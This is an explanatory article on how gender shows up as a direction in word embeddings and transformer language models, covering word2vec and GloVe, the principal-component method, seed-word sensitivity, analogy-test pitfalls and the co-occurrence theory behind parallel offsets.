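# Gender directions in word embeddings and language models

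## Background: word vectors, gender as a direction, and the question of discovered categories

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called its vector. A program learns the numbers from large amounts of text, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", and researchers call the line along which these steps run a gender direction. Gender directions appear in the simple embeddings of the 2010s and in the transformer networks behind current language models. Nobody labels words as masculine or feminine during training, so researchers can use measurements of these directions to study the old question of whether a learner finds the division between the sexes or genders, or whether speakers or researchers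 supply it.

### Learning a word from its neighbours

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with "ongchoi", a word few English readers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, as spinach and chard often are, can guess that it is a leafy green.

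The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count, for each word, how often every other word appears within a few places of it. These counts form a vector with tens of thousands of entries, mostly zeros. Word2vec, a family of methods that began with *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), learns shorter vectors instead, usually of 50 to 1,000 numbers. One version predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. The common form of skip-gram works as follows.

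Every word starts with two random vectors, one for its role as the target and one for its role as a neighbour. The program moves through the text, and at "a tablespoon of apricot jam" it takes "apricot" as the target, with vector w, and "jam" as a neighbour, with vector c. It computes the probability that the neighbour is genuine:

P(genuine | w, c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c·w))

Here c·w is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The program then shifts both vectors a little to raise the probability. It also draws some random words, say "Tolstoy" and "matrix", and shifts the vectors to lower the probability for those. Once training ends, researchers keep the vectors and no longer need the predictions.

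The procedure doesn't refer to gender, but the vectors still reflect it because they depend on which words occur near each other. "Throne" and "crown" occur near both "king" and "queen", while "his" occurs more often near "king" and "her" more often near "queen", and the vectors reflect both patterns. GloVe differs from word2vec in using co-occurrence statistics for the whole corpus, and fastText differs in also building vectors for fragments of words. All three are static, so "nurse" has the same vector whether the nurse in the sentence is a man or a woman.

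A transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the standard architecture for large language models, drops that restriction. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which depends on the surrounding text, or only on the earlier text if the model reads left to right. "Nurse" therefore starts from the same table entry in "He works as a nurse" and "She works as a nurse" but can have quite different activations a few layers later. These activations can encode the gender of the particular nurse, whereas a static vector combines all uses of the word in the corpus.

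Transformers still have a fixed output table, with one vector for each token the model might produce next. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final activation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) treats the activations and the output table as two separate places where a concept may have a direction.

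### Offsets, cosines and projections

In a simplified example with invented numbers, words are points on a graph whose horizontal axis stands for royalty and vertical axis for gender, with feminine upwards. "Man" is at (1, −1), "woman" at (1, 1), "king" at (4, −1) and "queen" at (4, 1), forming a rectangle. Queen minus king and woman minus man both equal (0, 2), because royalty cancels and gender remains. King − man + woman therefore equals queen exactly. Other relationships can show the same pattern. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) gives the example that France minus Paris is close to Italy minus Rome.

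The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In the drawing, the cosine between "king" and "queen" is 15/17, or about 0.88, mostly because both lie far out on the royal axis. The cosine between the two offsets is 1, and this is the value relevant to gender. When reading a result, it helps to check whether it compares word vectors or offsets.

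Dividing the offset (0, 2) by its length gives the unit vector (0, 1), which is the gender direction in the drawing. A word's projection onto this direction is the dot product of the word's vector with (0, 1). Researchers use this signed length as the word's gender score. "Queen" scores 1 and "king" scores −1. If "nurse" were at (0, 0.6), it would score 0.6, even though dictionary definitions of "nurse" don't include being a woman.

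Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, none with a clear meaning, so the gender offset is spread across all of them. Offsets from different word pairs are also only partly similar. Researchers therefore choose several seed pairs, such as she/he and woman/man, and combine their differences into one direction, or keep several directions and call their span a gender subspace.

Park and colleagues point out a further difficulty in transformers, where training constrains only the dot products between activations and output vectors. If we stretch and shear all the output vectors with an invertible matrix and apply the compensating matrix to the activations, the model makes exactly the same predictions, but the angles between the output vectors change. Training therefore does not determine the ordinary cosine between a gender direction and, for example, an English–French direction. Park and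 colleagues propose a principled, though not the only possible, alternative: an inner product (the general name for operations like the dot product) under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles.

### Three meanings of "linear representation"

People who claim that a model represents gender linearly may be claiming any of three things, which Park and colleagues separate:

1. Subspace: the differences woman − man, queen − king and others like them all lie in one common subspace, ideally a single line.
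2. Measurement: a linear probe can read from an activation whether the text concerns a man or a woman.
3. Intervention: adding a suitable vector to an activation changes the gender in the output and leaves other properties alone.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They collect sentences whose gender they know, record the activations at some layer, fit the classifier to part of the data and test it on the rest. They use activations because they can learn little from outputs about what produced them. *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II* (Mueller, 2026) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that labels "The movie was great" and "I hated it" correctly but is just a short list of keywords.

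Probes can mislead because they exploit anything that correlates with the label. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for maleness could learn to detect French. A successful probe also shows only that a classifier can read the information, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

The three claims are mathematically connected. Park and colleagues prove that a common direction among output-word differences yields a measurement, and that a common direction among activations for matched contexts ("He is the monarch of England" against "She is the monarch of England") yields an intervention. Under their inner product, the two directions are the same. The proofs assume that a concept has two values and that the output word determines which one applies. This assumption fits "king" and "queen" well enough but fits "nurse"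 badly, because "nurse" does not specify a gender.

### What "gender" refers to

The word covers several things in this literature, and four of them matter for interpreting a gender direction.

- Biological sex is a matter of bodily characteristics. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, list chromosomes, gene expression and genitalia.
- Social gender covers the roles and norms that a society attaches to being a man or a woman, along with how people present themselves and how others perceive them.
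- Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes by the agreement they require from other words. French has two classes and some Bantu languages have many more. For inanimate nouns, *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translation, treats the assignment as purely morphological: a French table is feminine and there is nothing womanly about it.
- Stereotype is the expectation that a nurse will be a woman and an engineer a man. Cao and Daumé III (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, count such expectations as part of social gender. It helps to keep them apart here, because researchers often want to remove the tilt of "nurse" while leaving "mother" as it is.

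All of these boundaries can be disputed. Briggs and George (2023), in *What Even Is Gender?*, argue that the word "gender" doesn't refer to any single thing, and that many disputes about what gender "really" is come from treating different topics as one. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports the view that sex itself is partly a social construction. The fourfold division doesn't settle these disputes, but it lets us ask what a given measurement picked up.

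The English pronouns "she" and "he" mix sex, social gender and stereotype. Writers normally choose "she" based on a person's social gender, which for most people goes together with sex. The two can differ, as with the drag performers Cao and Daumé III mention, whom others call "she" on stage and "he" off it. The sentences around "she" also contain whatever the culture tends to write about women, including stereotypes. French "elle" and "il" add grammatical gender, since "elle" can also refer to a table.

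Pairs such as mother/father carry gender in their meaning, whether or not they refer to an actual person. Cao and Daumé III call this lexical gender. These words also carry associations other than gender. In *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) give the example of bachelor/spinster, where only the second word is an insult. They also point to widely used word lists that include "uterus" and "testosterone", which pull the measurement towards anatomy.

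Few researchers say which of these mixtures they are studying. Devinney and colleagues read 176 papers on gender bias in language technology. In their first batch of 126, 118 worked with exactly two genders, and 69 either gave no clear definition of gender or none that the surveyors could infer. They accept Judith Butler's theory that people produce gender through repeated acts and judge the field by it, but the count of missing definitions does not depend on the theory. Practice has improved in places. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) defines gender as the social category a model attributes to an imagined writer, and makes no claim about sex.

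### Discovered or stipulated

Here, a category is discovered if learners reach it because of how the world is structured, and stipulated if it rests on a convention. Chess bishops move diagonally because players agreed that they should, so someone who had never met a chess player or seen a rulebook could not work out the rule. By contrast, what some AI researchers call natural abstractions are summaries of the world that many different learners would arrive at because of its structure. For example, knowing the angle of each gear is enough to predict how a gearbox behaves, without tracking its atoms, so any competent learner has a reason to arrive at the angles.

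Discovered and conventional categories overlap, because once people follow a convention, it becomes a fact about the world that a learner can discover. A model that recovers the grammatical gender of every French noun, for example, has learned something true about French. The useful question is then whether learning a category requires information about bodies, a society's behaviour, or one language's rules.

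Agreement between separately trained models can be good evidence that they discovered a category, but it can mislead if the models share a source. Jurafsky and Martin, writing about words rather than models, give an example from biology. Smilodon, a placental mammal, and Thylacosmilus, a South American marsupial, were both hunters with the same long canines. Biologists credit the environment because the two lineages developed these teeth separately. If both animals had inherited the teeth from a common ancestor, the resemblance would not be evidence of the environment's influence. Language models that learned from overlapping text may well agree because of what they share.

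There are three rival explanations for why a gender direction appears in many models. The first is that it reflects structure in the world. Most human bodies fall into two groups that differ in many ways at once, and societies attach names, clothes, kinship terms and jobs to the difference. Knowing someone's group helps predict many other things about them, so a learner with almost any record of human life would make better predictions by tracking it.

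The direction may instead come from conventions in shared text. English pushes writers to choose between "he" and "she" even where gender has no bearing on the story. What people write is also a poor sample of what happens, which Stańczak and Augenstein call reporting bias. They separately describe the habit of writing "female politician" for a woman and plain "politician" for a man. Models trained on the same web pages would inherit the same habits. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023), which counts gendered words in corpora, acknowledges that text gives access to social gender only indirectly, through linguistic gender.

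The remaining possible cause is the measuring method. Averaging the differences between two lists of words produces a direction whatever the lists contain, unless the differences cancel exactly. A researcher who picks only masculine–feminine pairs has decided in advance that gender has two opposite poles. Devinney and colleagues criticise this habit, and Calado, in *Some Myths About Bias*, traces it to a broader "binary thinking". The particular words chosen, called seed words, also matter. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, set out to reproduce an earlier study by Antoniak and Mimno, whose main claim was that seed words can carry biases into the measurement.

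These explanations can all be partly right, and evidence against one often doesn't affect the other two. Shuffled or random word pairs test the method. If they produce a direction as strong as she/he does, the method can explain most of the result. If they don't, the method isn't the full explanation, but the test doesn't show whether the rest comes from bodies or texts. Similarly, if changing the gender component changes which pronoun a model produces, the component plays a part in the model's workings, but the intervention doesn't show where it came from.

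Testing whether a gender direction reflects the world or only the text requires comparing models trained on different kinds of data. Two models trained on English web pages would agree in either case, so even exact agreement between them would not settle the question. Turkish text is more informative because Turkish pronouns do not mark gender, though the language still has words for mother and father. Images would be better still, provided that no captions supply the categories. Employment statistics can show whether the gender score of "nurse" follows the share of women among nurses, but that comparison concerns stereotype and gives little evidence about sex.

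The answer may also depend on which sense of gender is meant. A learner might discover the categories "woman" and "man" from almost any record of human life. But "Mädchen", the German word for "girl", is grammatically neuter, and a learner could not work that out from information about girls without German text.

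## Measuring the gender direction in static word embeddings

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, the developers of word2vec, used offsets such as king − man + woman to complete analogies. The answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result, in this case "queen". The group also released a test of analogy questions. *Rehabilitation of Count-based Models for Word Vector Representations* (2014) reports that it has 19,544 questions, 8,869 about places and family members and 10,675 about grammar. Gender is one of many relationships in the test, and appears in questions such as "uncle is to aunt as boy is to what?"

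Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, used the same kind of offset to score a whole vocabulary. He trained a 500-dimensional skip-gram model on about 14 million student reviews from the website RateMyProfessors and subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". Each word's gender score was the cosine between its vector and this difference. "Ditzy", "flighty" and "goddess" scored as strongly feminine, and "jerk" as strongly masculine.

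Schmidt also removed every word's component along he − she and man − woman. In the altered space, "guy" rose from 1,826th to about sixth among the words nearest to "she". He then found 377 pairs of words, one with a masculine score and one with a feminine score, that were each other's nearest match in the altered space. He/she is first on the list, and genius/goddess, surgeon/nurse and philosophy/sociology appear further down. Wife/husband also appears, but with "wife" on the masculine side, because students mention wives when they write about male professors. A word's score therefore depends on the gender of the person being written about, which can be the opposite of the gender the word denotes.

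### The principal-component method

A single pair such as woman/man can give a misleading gender direction, because most words have more than one use. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "man" also occurs in "oh man!" and "man the station", and that "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "grandfather a regulation", while "grandmother" is never used that way. To remove gender from words such as "nurse", they needed a more reliable direction than one pair could give. They used a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding of Google News text, cut down to 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases. Their method has four steps.

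1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Choose ten seed pairs: three of pronouns (she/he, her/his and herself/himself), one of names (Mary/John) and six others (woman/man, girl/boy, gal/guy, female/male, mother/father and daughter/son).
3. For each pair, find the midpoint between the two vectors and measure both words from it. If d is the feminine vector minus the masculine one, the words lie at +d/2 and −d/2.
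4. Find the unit vector g that makes the sum of the squared projections, (d₁·g)² + … + (d₁₀·g)², as large as possible. This vector is the first principal component, and Bolukbasi and colleagues take it as the gender direction.

The second principal component is the best direction at right angles to g, the third is the best at right angles to both, and so on. The share of variance that g accounts for is the sum in step 4 divided by the sum of the squared lengths of the ten differences.

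A small example with four pairs in three dimensions shows how this works. Suppose the differences are

(1, 0.5, 0), (1, −0.5, 0), (1, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, −0.5).

All four differences have a 1 on the first axis, and each also has a nonzero value on the second or third. Each difference has a squared length of 1.25, so the total is 5. The first axis contributes 1 from each pair, or 4 in all, and the other two axes contribute 0.5 each. The first principal component is therefore (1, 0, 0), which accounts for 80% of the total, and the other two account for 10% each.

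Statistical software usually subtracts the mean from the data before it computes principal components. The mean difference here is (1, 0, 0), so subtracting it would leave (0, 0.5, 0), (0, −0.5, 0), (0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, −0.5). The shared axis would disappear, and the software would return the two axes on which the pairs differ from one another, each with 50% of the variance. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoid this by centring each pair on its own midpoint, which leaves the difference between the two words unchanged. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, do an equivalent calculation by stacking the differences in a matrix and taking its top singular vector without centring.

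Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a single component accounts for most of the variance among the ten differences in the news embedding. Responsibly's *Demo*, the documentation of a software package that includes their method, reports that the first component accounts for 60.5% of the variance in that embedding and the second for 12.7%. In a fastText embedding, the figures are 53.1% and 18.4%. The real differences are thus less alike than those in the example.

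Any ten vectors have a first principal component, so Bolukbasi and colleagues compared their result with chance. They drew ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, computed each component's share of the variance, and averaged the shares over 1,000 repetitions. The shares declined gradually, with no dominant component. This is expected because random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the components have almost equal shares. The control is weak, though, because differences between the vectors of real words are not random. A stricter control would use pairs of real words unrelated to gender.

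Because the projections are squared, the result stays the same if a researcher enters some pairs in reverse order. Reversing the second and fourth differences in the example leaves the share at 80%, although the average of the four differences no longer has any component along the shared axis. A high share shows that the pairs differ along a common line, but the researcher still has to check that the feminine words are all at the same end.

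Responsibly lists the projections onto g for well over a hundred word pairs in the news embedding, and the feminine word scores higher in nearly all of them. "She" scores 0.47 and "he" −0.36, while "queen" scores 0.35 and "king" −0.15. The exceptions include "husbands" (0.26), which scores higher than "wives" (0.08), so Schmidt's observation about professors also applies to news.

The list also shows that zero isn't a neutral midpoint. "Male" scores 0.08, slightly on the feminine side, though well below "female" at 0.28. Bolukbasi and colleagues guessed that this is because writers often use "male" in phrases such as "male nurse". "Men" scores only −0.06, compared with 0.34 for "women". Comparing the scores of two words is therefore safer than relying on the sign of one.

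### The crowd tests

To test whether the seed pairs match what people mean by gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked US crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to suggest words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and words that fit a stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". From each list, the researchers kept the 50 feminine and 50 masculine words that workers suggested most often. They classified each word using one seed pair at a time. For she/he, a word counts as feminine if its vector is closer to "she" than to "he". Random guessing would classify about 50% of the words correctly.

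| Seed pair | Words gendered by definition | Stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| she/he | 92% | 89% |
| her/his | 84% | 87% |
| woman/man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary/John | 75% | 87% |
| herself/himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter/son | 93% | 91% |
| mother/father | 91% | 85% |
| gal/guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl/boy | 90% | 86% |
| female/male | 84% | 75% |

Most of the figures are between 80% and 90%, so the pairs capture what the workers had in mind. But the averages are about 86% for stereotypes and 88% for definitions, so the direction mixes two senses of gender that we would like to keep apart. Closeness to "she" predicts that both "waitress" and "sewing" are feminine, but it doesn't show that only "waitress" refers to women by definition.

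Occupations gave a weaker match. Ten workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared these ratings with the occupations' projections onto she − he and found a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Many occupations must therefore rank quite differently on the two measures, although the researchers call the correlation strong.

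### How prominent is the gender direction?

A claim that gender is a prominent direction in an embedding can mean at least three things:

- The direction accounts for much of the variance among the differences between seed pairs.
- It accounts for much of the variation in the whole vocabulary.
- It separates gendered words from other words, or feminine words from masculine ones.

The 60.5% figure applies only to the ten seed pairs. Researchers chose these pairs because they differ in gender, so we would expect gender to account for much of the difference between the words in each pair. If the pairs had been singular and plural nouns, the top component would presumably have been grammatical number, but its share would not show that number is the main thing the embedding encodes.

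For a wider set of words, Bolukbasi and colleagues define a measure called DirectBias. With its strictness parameter set to 1, it is the average size of the cosine between g and each word in a list of words that ought to be neutral, ignoring the sign:

DirectBias = average of |cos(w, g)|

It averaged 0.08 over 327 occupations, and they conclude that many occupation words have a substantial component along g. If word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, a random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.046. An average of 0.08 also means that g carries at least 0.64% of the occupations' squared length, on average, compared with 0.33% for a typical direction. So g matters more for occupations than a typical direction does, but its share is far below 60%. Both comparisons are rough, because real word vectors are not spread evenly.

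Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 48,088 frequent words of the same embedding against each of the ten seed pairs separately. The scores roughly followed a bell curve with a mean close to zero. Most words are near the middle and the strongly gendered ones are in the tails, so the vocabulary doesn't divide into feminine and masculine groups.

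Dev and Phillips ran the stricter control with real words. They trained a GloVe embedding on 4.57 billion tokens of Wikipedia and kept the 100,000 most frequent words. They projected all of these words onto the ten-dimensional subspace spanned by the differences within their ten gendered word pairs. They then computed the singular values, which measure how far the words extend along each of ten perpendicular directions. The first value was almost twice the second, so the squared projections onto the first direction summed to nearly four times those onto the second. The remaining values declined slowly.

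They then repeated the procedure with other ways of building the subspace. Neither pairs of random words nor random unit vectors gave such a drop after the first value. Pairs that joined a gendered word to a random one, such as chair/woman, gave a smaller drop.

The result for random word pairs is good evidence that the dominant direction depends on the gendered words and not just on subtracting ten pairs of words. But half-gendered pairs such as chair/woman contain no contrast between feminine and masculine, so part of the drop may come from something else gendered words share, perhaps that nearly all of them refer to people. The experiment also covers only ten of the 300 dimensions, so it shows that one direction stands out among those the seed pairs span, but not how that direction compares with the other 290.

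Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, measured gender associations across much of the vocabulary of a GloVe and a fastText embedding, both trained on web pages. They calculated an effect size for each word instead of projecting it onto g. They took the word's average cosine with eight feminine words (female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter, sister), subtracted its average cosine with eight masculine counterparts, and divided by the standard deviation of all sixteen cosines. By convention, an effect size is medium from 0.5 and large from 0.8.

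Among the 100,000 most frequent GloVe words, 48% had at least a medium association with one gender or the other. Because the effect size is divided by the standard deviation, it measures how consistently a word is closer to one list than to the other, not how much of the word's vector concerns gender. A word with a cosine of 0.101 with all eight feminine words and 0.099 with all eight masculine ones has an effect size of 2, which is very large, although the two averages barely differ. The 48% figure therefore doesn't show that half the vocabulary is strongly gendered.

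The study's main finding is that common words tend to be on the masculine side:

| Most frequent words | Closer to masculine list, GloVe | Closer to masculine list, fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

Caliskan and colleagues interpret this as a masculine default in everyday English, but some of it may instead come from word frequency. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves that in skip-gram embeddings, under idealised conditions, a cosine test comparing one masculine word with one feminine word gives a neutral word a score of zero only if the two gender words are equally common. The paper argues that the same is true of GloVe. If masculine words are more frequent in the web pages, frequent words could end up closer to them for reasons unrelated to meaning.

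The words give some support to this worry. When Caliskan and colleagues clustered 1,000 frequent masculine-associated words, they found stereotypical topics such as sports, engineering, religion and war, but also a cluster of numbers, dates and measurements and another of foreign words such as "con" and "que". Writers may mention dates more often in histories that are mostly about men, but it is harder to explain why the Spanish words for "with" and "that" would have a masculine association in English.

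The evidence on separating gendered words from others is stronger, though qualified. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and averaged the absolute gender scores of three groups of words. The average was 0.522 for 164 words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", 0.450 for 68 stereotyped words and 0.119 for 200 random words. The stereotyped words scored almost as high as the gendered ones, and both groups scored well above the random words. However, high scores were to be expected for the gendered and stereotyped words, because they came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated with the she − he direction.

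Zhang and colleagues chose their words independently of the direction, and the results were much worse. They used 13 pairs of animal names, such as hen/rooster, and 58 words for personality traits that the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a psychological questionnaire from the 1970s, classes as desirable in men or in women. Depending on the measure and the list, agreement with the expected gender averaged between 0.17 and 0.42 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On evenly split lists, this means that about 59% to 71% of the words were classified correctly. With woman/man as the seed pair, one measure classified "bull" as feminine. The 80% to 90% figures are probably an upper estimate, because the crowd workers had suggested the gendered words that came to mind most easily.

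### Dependence on the seed pairs

The choice of seed pairs matters even when all the pairs share a strong common direction. In the earlier example, a word at (0.1, −0.4, 0) has a dot product of −0.1 with the first difference, (1, 0.5, 0), which makes it slightly masculine. Its dot product with the second, (1, −0.5, 0), is 0.3, which makes it feminine. With the principal component, it is 0.1. The results differ because each pair's difference also includes the second axis, which is unrelated to the shared contrast.

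Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens in the news embedding. They scored 320 professions with each of the ten seed pairs in turn, using four published measures of bias. Two of these, a plain projection and a difference of cosines, are identical when there is only one pair. "Surgeon", for example, is masculine by she/he and feminine by woman/man. The ten pairs' agreement on which professions were feminine and which masculine had a kappa of 0.45 for the two identical measures, 0.42 for a projection that keeps the original vector lengths, and 0.29 for a measure that counts feminine and masculine words among a profession's 100 nearest neighbours.

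Only about a quarter of the professions kept the same sign across all ten seed pairs on the projection measures. If the signs had been random, about one in 500 would have done so, so the pairs have a good deal in common. A change of sign also matters little for a profession that scores close to zero. But switching from one seed pair to another moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation in about two thirds of cases.

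Small changes in spelling had similar effects. With she/he, "surgeon" is masculine and "surgeons" is feminine. When Zhang and colleagues replaced gal/guy with Gal/Guy, agreement on the professions fell to a kappa of 0.03, barely better than chance. This may be partly because "Guy" is also a man's first name.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that if several word pairs have roughly the same difference vector, projecting onto any of them gives roughly the same scores, so king/queen would serve as well as man/woman. The reasoning is sound, but in practice the difference vectors aren't similar enough. If the ten differences in the news embedding were identical, the first component would account for 100% of the variance instead of 60.5%.

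They don't have the same confidence in cosine tests such as the one Caliskan and colleagues used. In such a test, "door" comes out as more masculine than "curtain" when the gender words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more feminine when they are "man" and "woman". Both results count as statistically significant, and the effect size is automatically the largest possible because there is only one word on each side.

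Combining several words makes the direction steadier. Dev and Phillips averaged ten common women's names, subtracted the average of ten common men's names, and compared the result with the direction from their ten gendered pairs. The cosine between the two directions was 0.81, an angle of about 36 degrees. Two unrelated directions in 300 dimensions would usually be within a few degrees of a right angle, so names and gendered words clearly reflect much the same contrast. The two directions aren't interchangeable, because about a third of the squared length of either is perpendicular to the other. The results of Zhang and colleagues therefore cast more doubt on scores from a single pair, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used to rank occupations, than on g.

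Averaging doesn't help if the words on a list share the same unwanted association. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected seed words from earlier studies and tested them on three English corpora. They warn that researchers often reuse seeds in settings where nobody has checked them. *[Re] Badder Seeds* reproduces their results and adds that a systematic method for choosing seeds is still at an early stage of development. Seed lists can also contain plain mistakes. A longer list in the code in Schmidt's post has "herself" on the masculine side as well as the feminine one.

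The problem extends beyond seed words. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) points out that researchers have not agreed on what evidence is needed to trust a bias measure. Until they do, a sensible check is to recompute a result with several reasonable sets of word pairs and see whether it holds.

### What analogies can show

The king − man + woman analogy is still the best-known evidence for a gender direction, but it is weaker than it looks because most studies exclude the three input words as possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, explains that the word nearest to the computed point is often one of these three, typically the one the offset is added to (here, "king"). *Robust Handling of Polysemy via Sparse Representations* (2018) confirms that the original evaluation by Mikolov and colleagues also excluded the input words.

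We can see the effect by changing the drawing from the previous section, where "king" was at (4, −1) and "queen" at (4, 1). If "man" and "woman" differ less than "king" and "queen" do, say at (1, −0.45) and (1, 0.45), then king − man + woman is (4, −0.1). Its cosine is 0.976 with "king" and 0.964 with "queen", so the nearest word is "king". If "king" is excluded, the program returns "queen" and the answer counts as correct, although the offset covers less than half the distance from "king" to "queen".

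If "queen" is already the closest remaining word to "king", the offset may contribute nothing. Linzen therefore proposes baselines that leave out part of the calculation. One omits "man" and "woman" and returns the nearest neighbour of "king". Another omits only "man" and returns the word most similar to both "king" and "woman". To the extent that these baselines answer the questions correctly, a high score on the test isn't evidence of parallel offsets.

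The same rule can create stereotypes that aren't in the embedding. Responsibly gives the example "she is to volleyball as he is to what?" in the news embedding. Without the rule, the nearest word to volleyball − she + he is "volleyball" itself (cosine 0.68), followed by "football" (0.59). With the rule, the answer is "football", which makes the embedding appear to assign one sport to each gender.

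Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, make this criticism of the field in general. Under the usual rule, the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." cannot be "doctor", however neutral that word may be. They accept that embeddings contain human biases but argue that analogies are probably the wrong tool for finding them, and that researchers' use of analogies has exaggerated some biases and perhaps hidden others.

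Bolukbasi and colleagues used a different procedure with the same limitation. Their program searched for pairs of words whose difference is close to parallel with she − he and whose vectors are at most 1 apart. It could never return doctor/doctor, because the difference between a word and itself is zero and has no direction. Crowd workers judged 150 of the resulting pairs. At least half of the workers who saw a given pair rated it as appropriate to gender for 72 pairs, such as queen/king, and as a stereotype for 29, such as nurse/surgeon. The embedding therefore contains stereotyped pairs, but this procedure can't measure how common they are compared with words that the embedding treats alike.

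Zhang and colleagues apply the criticism to the example in the paper's title. They conclude that "homemaker" appears as the counterpart of "computer programmer" because "man" and "woman" have very similar vectors, not because of gender bias. Subtracting one and adding the other hardly changes the vector for "computer programmer", so the program returns a near neighbour of that word.

Most of these objections to analogies don't apply to g. The principal-component method compares the differences between paired words directly, without searching for a nearest word or excluding any answers, so the 60.5% share doesn't depend on analogy tests such as the one about the king and the queen.

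## Theory: why text statistics produce a straight gender direction

The ten gendered word pairs in the news embedding differ largely along the same line, although word2vec trains on one word and one neighbour at a time and never compares king/queen with man/woman. The line comes from a regularity in the text. If "she" replaces "he" at about the same rate in text about monarchs as in text about actors, training turns that constant rate into a constant difference between vectors.

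### From co-occurrence counts to offsets

Skip-gram computes the probability that a neighbour is genuine as 1 / (1 + exp(−c·w)), so c·w is the logarithm of the odds that it is genuine. Training loss is lowest when these odds match the actual ratio of genuine to false neighbours in the training data.

Suppose the program draws k random words for every genuine neighbour and picks each random word as often as it occurs in the text. The pair (w, c) then turns up as a genuine pair in proportion to p(w,c), the probability that a word and its neighbour are w and c. It turns up as a random pair in proportion to k·p(w)·p(c). The best dot product is therefore

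w·c = log [p(w,c) / (k·p(w)·p(c))] = PMI(w,c) − log k

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. It is 0 when the two rates are equal and 0.69 (the natural log of 2) when the words occur together twice as often as chance predicts. Levy and Goldberg proved the identity in 2014.

Since p(w,c) / p(w) is the share of w's neighbours that are c, written p(c|w), subtracting the identity for "king" from the one for "queen" gives

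(queen − king)·c = log [p(c|queen) / p(c|king)]

The constant log k and the overall frequency of c cancel in both queen − king and woman − man. If the queen/king ratio equals the woman/man ratio for every context word c, the two offsets have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors also span the whole space, the two offsets must be identical.

Pennington, Socher and Manning, who developed GloVe, conjectured in 2014 that analogies work because of such ratios. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) proved this for skip-gram in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, showing that the offsets are equal if and only if the ratios match for every word in the vocabulary. The proof assumes that the dot products fit the PMI values exactly.

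Some made-up percentages show how this works. Each of the four middle columns gives the share of a word's neighbours that are "he", "she" or "crown".

| Neighbour | man | woman | king | queen | woman/man ratio | queen/king ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| she | 1% | 4% | 0.5% | 2% | 4 | 4 |
| crown | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1 |

"Crown" is a hundred times as common near "king" and "queen" as near "man" and "woman", but it is equally common near "king" and "queen", so royalty cancels in the ratio. For both pairs, the log ratios for "he", "she" and "crown" are −1.39, 1.39 and 0. If the context vectors for these three words are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the log ratios are the coordinates of the offsets, so queen − king and woman − man are both (−1.39, 1.39, 0).

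Suppose the corpus comes from a country with a reigning queen, and "crown" makes up 2% of the neighbours of "queen" instead of 1%. The queen/king ratio for "crown" becomes 2, with a log of 0.69, and queen − king becomes (−1.39, 1.39, 0.69). The offset for woman − man is unchanged. The cosine between the two offsets is 0.94, an angle of about 19 degrees.

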